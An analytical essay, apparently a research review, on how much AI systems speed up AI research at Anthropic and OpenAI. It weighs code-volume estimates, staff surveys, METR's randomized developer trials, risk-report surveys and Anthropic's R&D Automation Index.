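People may also write more code because it has become fun. Unlike padding, coding for pleasure takes time from other work, so it affects the estimate differently. A researcher who codes 5.7 times as fast and raises her coding time from 50% to 70% of her total produces eight times as much code. If the elasticity is 1.5, this is the best use of her time and her uplift is 2.9. If it is 1, she has needlessly cut her other work by 40%, and her uplift is 2.2. In an extreme case, she would code 4.2 times as fast and spend 95% of her time on it. She would still produce eight times as much code, but with an elasticity of 1 her research output would be lower than before AI.

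Staff at Anthropic aren't close to that extreme, given that the median employee spends more time in meetings than a year ago. But a milder version seems quite likely, and Kwa thinks the problem gets worse as uplift rises.

His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks these discounts add up to more than Kwa assumes. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code, which the simple formula converts to an uplift of 1.6. He agrees that an uplift of two is plausible for a single researcher, but he objects to changing one's mind so much because of one metric. He is also more worried that Anthropic's count includes people who don't do research. Some of them presumably build products such as Claude Code, and their extra output doesn't speed up research very much.

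The coding share, which Kwa fixes at one half while acknowledging that a thorough analysis should vary it, is about as important as any of these corrections. The simple formula gives the following uplifts:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | 8 times the code | 4.4 times (corrected for length) | 2.5 times (Rush's guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
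| 60% | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

If coding took up a third of the time, the uplift is exactly a factor of two, even if every new line of code is as good as an old one. People who mostly design experiments and interpret results may well have spent less than a third of their time coding, while engineers who build training software probably spent more than half. Anthropic's count includes both groups, so no single row describes the whole company.

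Other considerations push the estimate up. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, his simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. OpenAI's researchers already take many of their technical problems to agents, so AI probably does speed up that work to some extent. Code per person was also still rising during the second quarter, and Kwa extrapolates the trend to more than ten times the baseline by the end of June.

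He thinks an uplift below two would require very large effects from padding, barely useful code or badly spent time. That seems too confident, because his central correction for length brings the simple estimate down to 2.1, and a small further discount for unneeded code would take it below two. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 seems a fair reading of the eightfold figure.

Greenblatt's estimate was even lower. In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Anthropic's code per engineer had been 5.8 times the baseline in the preceding quarter, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.4. He thought reasonably informed Anthropic employees would also put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to the fourfold rise in output that the median respondent reported in the company's staff poll.

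### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

To account for the limited number of chips on which researchers can test ideas, Kwa borrows a rule from Greenblatt, which has the same Cobb-Douglas form as his own model:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so if researchers worked twice as fast and had twice the computing power for experiments, research would go twice as fast. If computing power is held constant to isolate the effect of AI, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this to explain why his estimate of uplift can exceed two even though Anthropic said in April that AI had left it "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress.

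But Greenblatt's calculation has a second step, which Kwa leaves out. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt applies the rule only to progress in algorithms (better methods that get more out of the same chips). He assumes that the third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs doesn't speed up, so if algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, overall AI progress is about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace therefore takes an uplift of about 5.3 instead of 3.5. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

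Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The choice makes a big difference:

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 2.8 | AI progress at an uplift of 2.8 | Uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Uplift that doubles AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 3.5 | 5.3 |
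| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress are higher. As Greenblatt understands it, the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic's own estimate was roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would be about 40 if it meant the fourfold figure from its staff poll. Greenblatt doubts that so much is necessary. His calculation gives 40 only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25, which would make labour count for a third as much as computing power. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether the company gives labour that little weight or is heavily discounting the poll.

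The form of the rule is uncertain too. A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity from data on AI firms in two ways, with opposite results. The estimate based on total research computing power was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power are good substitutes. The estimate based on the number of experiments a firm could run near the scale of its frontier models was about zero, which means that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

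With Greenblatt's weights but these elasticities instead of an elasticity of one, an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress about 1.9 times as fast in the first case and no faster in the second. So if the rule has the wrong form, it probably overstates the speed-up. The elasticity estimates are weak evidence, since firms steadily increased their computing power over the same period for other reasons, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

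*My picture of the present in AI* starts from a lower speedup and discounts it in a similar way. It estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are part of overall progress.

Kwa doesn't find a speed-up of less than two reassuring. He estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's rule would multiply the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year without help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, total input would be 5.1 times as large, though AI alone would only just have doubled it. Capabilities would not necessarily improve five times as fast, because new ideas get harder to find. Still, Anthropic's threshold counts only AI's contribution, so research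 could accelerate a great deal before the company reached it.

A later estimate based on Anthropic's test scores is a little higher than the results of these calculations. The Indian Express reports that METR found the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But that figure includes the effects of causes other than AI, and it covers newer models than the code data does.

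### Whether execution or ideas limit AI research

Kwa and Greenblatt both treat research output as growing when people get more work done. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes Anthropic's suggestion about where this leads. He accepts that the progress in coding is real but argues that the company has shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that can autonomously do anything a human can, and says that reaching it will take new ideas, not just better-optimised code.

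Marcus was responding to Anthropic's June essay, which had anticipated a version of this objection. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can give a model the judgement to choose the right problems. But it thinks AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas like the Transformer, the architecture behind current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to pick problems well, people can set directions while Claude does the rest, so each person can steer far more work than before.

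Marcus is right that humans are still in control. In the April statement that Kwa quotes, Anthropic placed the acceleration in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". According to The Indian Express, METR found in November that human researchers still controlled the process and used AI largely as an assistant. But AI can speed up research a good deal without directing it. Kwa's estimate counts only AI's contribution to code, and most of his assumptions still give a speedup of around two times or more.

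Good ideas may not keep up with faster execution. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5% and everything else became instantaneous, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times as fast, ignoring limits on computing power. This assumes that people who spend all their time setting directions come up with 20 times as many good ones. A team that can test ten ideas in the time it used to need for one has to find nine more worth testing, and faster coding may not help it find them any sooner.

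*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes possible bottlenecks between better models and faster research. If agents help with only some parts of the work, for instance because they lack taste, shortages of human labour or of computing power for experiments could hold back improvements in algorithms.

Anthropic writes that working with capable models has led to an "explosion" of new ideas, initiatives and tools, far more than it can pursue. That is some evidence against a shortage of ideas so far, but it makes choosing between them more important, and the company says its models are still worse than people at choosing well. Recent history doesn't clearly favour either side. Reasoning models, the apparent cause of the acceleration that Epoch AI found, support Marcus's view because they were a new approach and not just another round of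 fixes. But developers also had to make the approach work at scale, and faster experiments might bring the next such idea sooner.

Marcus and Anthropic could both be right, because he is asking what it takes to reach general intelligence and the company is mostly describing how fast research on current approaches is moving. AI research could go twice as fast for years without producing the new ideas he thinks are necessary.

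The disagreement matters more for other sciences. Amodei's forecast for biology rests on the importance of a few discoveries, while his company's essay argues that most progress in AI is incremental. If both are right, automating execution should help AI research more than biology, and a large speed-up at Anthropic would be a poor guide to how much the same tools could speed up biology.

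## Staff estimates and randomized trials

Code is only part of what researchers produce, so estimating their total output from code requires assumptions about the rest of their work. An AI company can avoid those assumptions by asking staff how much more they get done with AI, or by running a randomized trial. Anthropic's staff give higher figures than its code records suggest, but people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

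### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was also around four, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanied the model). The company describes the method in section 2.3.5 of its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

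Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower". Many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or the details of the question, and METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company doesn't say how much lower, but it still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

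Anthropic's question is fairly good because it asks about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, to exclude the dashboards and side projects that exist only because agents make them easy. But respondents may not follow the instruction. METR guesses that they think of the tasks they now do with AI and estimate how long those would have taken by hand, which would include the dashboards and side projects.

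The typical answer of four is also hard to reconcile with the code records, from which Kwa's simplest model estimates an uplift of 2.4 for that quarter. For the uplift to reach four, AI would also have to make the other half of the job (reading, thinking and meetings) nearly three times as fast. It probably helps with some of that work, but not that much, so the typical respondent probably overestimated the uplift.

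Fourfold is also much higher than the average in the company's previous study. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, compared with the 28% and 20% they recalled for a year earlier. About one in seven thought their productivity had more than doubled. These averages are less precise than they look because respondents to the study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, recalled the previous year in bands such as "0-20% more done in the same time".

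The company thought the 50% figure roughly matched its records, because merged pull requests (packages of code changes) per engineer had risen by 67% when they adopted Claude Code. But if coding is half of the job, 67% more code gives an uplift of only about 1.3 in the same simple model. So staff probably overestimated the uplift a little in 2025 too.

Some of the jump between the two surveys must be real, since the best models in August 2025 were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and code per engineer more than doubled between the end of 2025 and spring 2026. But Anthropic asked different questions in each survey, so the answers don't show how fast uplift grew.

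### The early-2025 trial

The main reason to doubt such answers is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. It paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their existing projects. The developers chose their own tasks and described each one in advance. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard on average.

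Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%.

The low end of the interval is close to zero, so the slowdown may have been small. It is more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because their estimates would have been off by more than 20 percentage points even if AI had made their work take only 2% longer. But METR knows of no other study that compared self-reports with a field experiment for the same people and the same quantity, which means that much of the scepticism about staff surveys is based on a study of 16 programmers.

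The slowdown itself shows very little about Anthropic in 2026. The participants worked on large codebases they knew very well, where an AI lacks much of the background knowledge they had. Anthropic points out that its staff tend not to give Claude tasks of that kind. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic.

The models used in the trial are also long out of date. They were from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, which could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

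People may still misjudge the newer models, but nobody knows by how much. If they still think work with AI takes two-thirds of the time it really takes, a reported fourfold gain is about 2.7-fold. If their error is a fixed 40 percentage points, the same report corresponds to a 3.6-fold gain. They should at least be less likely to mistake a slowdown for a speedup when an agent finishes in an afternoon what would have taken most of a week.

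### How self-reports go wrong

People who work with an AI have to write instructions, wait and check the result, and they can easily forget these scattered minutes. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, reported time savings clustered at the two extremes. Some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Someone who remembers the ten minutes the model took to write a function, but forgets the hour spent fixing it, will report a gain that didn't happen. Running several agents makes time even harder to track. Participants in METR's later trial found it hard to report their time at all, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy.

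Staff also find it harder to estimate how long work would take without AI once they stop working that way. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, so any estimate of how long a task would take by hand was a guess based on old experience. Skills also fade, as several engineers told the company in interviews. Suppose an engineer produced 10 units of work a week before AI and produces 20 with it, but is now so out of practice that she would manage only 8 alone. She can truthfully report that AI multiplies her output by 2.5, although she produces only twice as much as she did before AI.

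Engineers also choose which tasks to give to AI, and those tasks are not typical. Anthropic's staff described handing over work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and keeping most of the design decisions. An engineer who answers a survey by recalling her last few sessions with Claude is therefore thinking of the tasks where it helps most. On average, respondents would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and relief at avoiding tedious work may lead them to overestimate the gain.

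A single low-value task can also distort an estimate of AI's speedup for the whole week. METR illustrates this with an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it and AI doesn't help with anything else, her week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so she could report that she was almost four times as fast. But if the website is worth no more to her than four hours of her usual work, AI has added nothing to the value of her week.

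From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median estimates of AI's effect ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for value, compared with 3 times for speed.

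METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value. It was also surprised that two of the value questions, which it had meant to be equivalent, gave noticeably different results. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work would have delivered half as much in one month, but respondents often didn't answer that consistently. This suggests that many of them can't estimate the quantity to within a factor of 1.5.

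The largest claims look especially weak. Seven people gave a figure of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. It found the claims of two others suspicious and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

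In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. The company looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff underrated.

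Survey results also depend on who answers. About 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire, even though METR paid most participants. For its 2025 study, Anthropic got 68 responses from posts in internal channels and another 64 from 207 people it messaged directly. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have wanted to be positive about its product.

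METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR leans towards thinking that its staff's estimates are closer to the truth because they know about the early-2025 trial. But the staff may give that trial too much weight and underestimate their gains, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

### The trial developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using the same method with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

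| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, but both later intervals include zero. METR also thinks the later estimates are unreliable, because so many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to join a study that would forbid it on half of their tasks. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

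This can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with an agent. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If she withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it records a saving of only 10%.

Adding those tasks back can also give the wrong answer, because she might never have spent 40 hours on them without AI, in which case the agent didn't save her 36 hours. Leaving such tasks out makes AI look less useful than it is, while counting the full time they would take by hand makes it look more useful than it is. METR suspects that this problem affected both of its trials to some extent, since people probably chose some tasks with AI in mind even in early 2025.

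METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, although METR thinks people refused mainly because they expected more from AI. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others told METR that how much documentation or how many tests they wrote depended on whether they could use AI, so the two conditions didn't always produce the same work.

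METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, an outside re-analysis, uses values chosen to lean towards high speed-ups, to explore the effects of selection, and estimates a 20% speed-up. That is still far below the speed-ups that Anthropic staff report, but no re-analysis can recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

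The refusals may be evidence that AI helps. Kwa argues that people would not prefer AI so strongly without some real speed-up. He is probably right, since they were turning down paid work on projects of their own choosing. But people can also prefer AI because it makes the work more pleasant. One of the original developers, asked to return for the second trial, was torn, explaining, "I really like using AI!" The early-2025 participants also believed AI was helping them while it was slowing them down, so a preference for using it is weak evidence of the size of the gain.

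### Staff surveys as evidence of low risk

A developer can also use a staff survey to argue that its AI is not yet dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its models had by then reached the top of most of its automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

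METR reviewed that argument in March and April 2026 and found several faults. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. If all 16 had thought there was a 45% chance of automating a junior researcher's job, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that this was unlikely, even though a 45% chance would not be a very low risk.

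The framing may also have encouraged low answers. The questionnaire began with an explanation that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk tier, and the crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers the framing and the small sample minor issues. It objects more strongly to the coarse answer options, and to relying on employees to predict what a model could do with better tools when people are poor judges of how much AI already helps them.

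Five of the 16 did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misjudged the threshold, taking it to be different or easier, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR warns that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic did not contact anyone whose first answer implied low risk, so the follow-up could not correct answers that understated the risk.

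One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

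METR also objected to the argument behind the survey. A model that can't replace researchers might still do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. That could speed up AI progress enormously, so a model could be dangerous even without full automation.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model, which had been publicly available for months, was automating any risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it redacted nothing and let METR say throughout that the review was under way.

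Anthropic has used the fourfold estimate from its March poll to argue both that risk is low and that acceleration is rapid. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview combined the estimate with another of how much progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that AI was making overall progress less than twice as fast. This helped Anthropic argue that the model was below the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In June, *When AI builds itself* presented the same poll as evidence that AI was already accelerating AI development.

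The two uses are compatible, because the research speed-up should be smaller than the researcher uplift. If staff exaggerated and the true uplift was two instead of four, Anthropic was even further below its threshold than it thought in April, but its claim in June was weaker. For the question about replacing a junior researcher, an answer that is too low is the dangerous error, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

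### What staff surveys can establish

Surveys are more convincing about the direction of change than its size. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 1.3 figure may well be too high, because participants in METR's trial around that time thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. But if people exaggerate by roughly the same factor each year, the upward trend is still real, and the growth in merged code at Anthropic fits it.

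Staff estimates can also show where people feel AI helps. Respondents to Anthropic's 2025 survey reported the smallest gains for design and planning. They used Claude most often for debugging, which 55% of them did every day. General enthusiasm for AI would not explain that difference between tasks, but it could explain why people who used AI more reported larger gains in METR's survey. AI may help them more, or people who already think highly of it may use it more and report larger gains.

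Anthropic's small surveys don't rank models well, although in principle a survey can, because someone who is too generous to one model will probably be too generous to the next. Of the 18 people asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work on the tools around it. About the same share had first declined to call this "unlikely" for Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview was clearly stronger on the company's tests. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered the numbers, as they had the last time, but it didn't hold any for Mythos Preview.

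The size of the effect is much harder to get from a survey. Better questions would help, and METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who might judge the gains less subjectively than the staff themselves. But even accurate answers would describe individuals' gains, and METR says it doesn't know how to turn them into an estimate of how much faster AI capabilities are advancing.

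## How much research AI systems do, by ratings and by tests

Employees are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them, even when they answer honestly. A developer can instead rate how much of each task AI did and how often agents succeeded, or give a model a research problem and score the result. These methods don't depend on anyone's memory, but someone has to define the task and judge how it went, and the judge is often another AI system.

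### Rating research tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks and look at which tasks a machine could do. In the United States they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs, but its descriptions are too broad for AI research. The first task listed for the closest job, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

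Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. The running category, for instance, includes watching training runs, catching problems and getting the run back on track. The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They also tried to divide tasks that need taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people seem to disagree about those tasks.

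They then rated how far current AI systems automate each task:

| Level | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| AL2 | Meaningful help with parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large chunks of the task, under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
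| AL5 ("autonomous") | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are quite subjective. The line between AL3 and AL4 is particularly hard to draw. If someone gives an agent a broad request and corrects it four times before accepting the result, one rater might call that supervision and another close direction.

Higher ratings also wouldn't show how near AI is to doing research without people, because nobody knows exactly which tasks it would have to take over. For example, if AI systems can share information in other ways, they might never need to write memos summarising their results. If they do research very differently from people, a list of human tasks could fail to reflect the change at all.

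### Anthropic's automation index

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's categories to sort what its agents produce. Anthropic used the scale to build an R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It published the index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how it oversees agents and divides its computing power.

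Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and documents, and its own models did much of the rating. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic describes AL5 as an AI system identifying a problem, working out what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution with no human involvement. Epoch AI's wording allows a little involvement. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, a company that requires a person to approve every change would have no work at AL5, however good its agents were. So the absence of AL5 work at Anthropic may reflect how the company chooses to operate as well as what Claude can do.

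The share at AL4 can jump even when AI has improved only slightly, because a task counts only once it crosses the line. Imagine a company with 100 tasks of equal size, whose raters give AL4 when AI does at least 80% of a task. Between February and August, AI's share of every task rises by five percentage points:

| Number of tasks | Done by AI in February | Done by AI in August | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
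| 1 | 82% | 87% | AL4 in both months |
| 25 | 77% | 82% | AL3, then AL4 |
| 74 | 60% | 65% | AL3 in both months |

AI's average share of the work has risen from 64% to 69%, so people have about a seventh less to do. But the headline figure, the share of tasks at AL4, has risen from 1% to 26%. It would not change if AI's share of every task rose by another five points.

Anthropic's tasks probably weren't bunched so closely below the threshold. If levels of automation follow a bell curve whose width stayed the same, and the February share was 1%, the published figures imply that the average task rose by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of a level in six months, which would be a large change. The lower number assumes that "more than 90%" at AL3 or above means 95%, and the higher one assumes it means just over 90%. The increase from under 1% to 26% could reflect a slight improvement or a large one, depending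 on how the tasks were distributed.

The index could also rise because the company adds work that nobody would have done by hand, such as the 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April. If AI led 1 of 100 tasks in February, and the company then added 34 tasks that AI led, AI's share would rise from 1% to 26% (35 of 134) without any change in how people did the original 100.

Even if accurate, the 26% figure wouldn't show how much faster research goes. Suppose the levels describe shares of the time that work used to take, and people now spend a quarter as long on the 26% that AI leads. If nothing else had changed, they would work about 1.24 times as fast. If they also spent half as long on the 64% or so that is at AL3, they would work about 2.1 times as fast, and most of the time saved would come from work that AI doesn't lead. These time savings are invented, but they show that the share at AL4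 is the wrong number for estimating uplift, because AI could make researchers a good deal faster while leading very little of their work.

The ratings may also be biased. Slack messages and documents contain only what people wrote down, so they may omit the hour a researcher spent thinking before she asked Claude to follow up a result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. As with staff surveys, a constant bias would distort the trend in the ratings less than their level.

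Human supervision at AL4 could mean anything from glancing at a summary to checking the work carefully. Glancing takes less time but lets more mistakes through. People can't follow every step when about 30,000 agents are working at once, and Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

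### How often agents succeed in real sessions

Anthropic also has Claude judge whether sessions with its coding agent succeed. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The most difficult tier is open-ended problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on these problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

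An increase in an agent's success rate from 26% to 76% could save people a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours by hand, briefing the agent and checking its work takes her one hour, and she has to do the whole task herself if the agent fails. With a 26% success rate, the average task takes her 6.9 hours, so she is 1.2 times as fast as before. With a 76% success rate, it takes 2.9 hours, and she is 2.7 times as fast. She would still spend about two-thirds of her time redoing the quarter of tasks on which the agent failed.

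A few corrections can often rescue a session, so most failures are probably less serious than the one in this example. But Claude can judge only what is in the record, so a session may count as a success even if an engineer finds a fault the next day. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the success rate. Over six months, engineers may have learned to write better instructions or to avoid giving Claude the kinds of problems it fails on. Anthropic says Claude has improved on tasks of every difficulty, so better models are probably the main reason for the increase, but they may not account for all 50 points.

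Code that works can also be hard for another engineer to build on. Anthropic's evidence about this is weaker because it comes from staff opinion. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, though not all staff agree.

The agents that OpenAI's researchers use still often need human help. The company had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But OpenAI reports that over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have removed some of the messiest work.

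Agents at Anthropic seem to need less help than this, but the companies measure different things. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length, and an open-ended problem can be short. An intervention may also be broader than a correction, since a researcher who answers an agent's question has arguably intervened without correcting anything. Anthropic's 76% is also for a single month, when its models were better than they had been over the winter, whereas OpenAI combined six months of results.

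In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a deadline for that goal, according to Jungco. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

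The claim is compatible with the high rate of interventions, because an intern works under direction and usually needs help. But the definition doesn't include a success rate, so it could arguably cover both a system that finished half of its three-day tasks after several corrections and a far more useful one that finished nearly all of them alone. Someone also has to turn a research question into a well-defined task before the intern can start. On Epoch AI's scale, such an intern would be between AL3 and AL4, depending on how closely people have to direct it.

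The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's chart of these results. By his reading, agents completed without intervention only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, agents succeeded without help 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and that this length was not much different in July.

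These figures are readings from the chart, since OpenAI's text doesn't give them, but they fit the finding about interventions. If people helped with more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone, even if every task eventually succeeded. The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time without help must therefore be shorter than four to eight hours, though not necessarily as short as 15 minutes.

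Naam's estimate that July was like the rest of the period and OpenAI's statement that success rates rose can both be true, because Naam was describing only success without help, while OpenAI included success with help. Agents could have succeeded more often because researchers got better at helping them. Researchers might also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would keep the unaided success rate flat even though the agents could do more.

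The 15-minute figure probably understates what agents can do alone. A researcher may step in because she has changed her mind or wants an answer sooner, and the agent might have succeeded if she had waited. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours, which is twelve times as long. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Part of the gap may exist because researchers can interrupt an agent at work, while nobody can interrupt one in a benchmark. But Epoch AI points out that research at a developer is also messier than a benchmark, since it can involve several projects at once, huge codebases and no clear criterion for success. Agents almost certainly need more help with that kind of work.

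### Tests with a fixed goal

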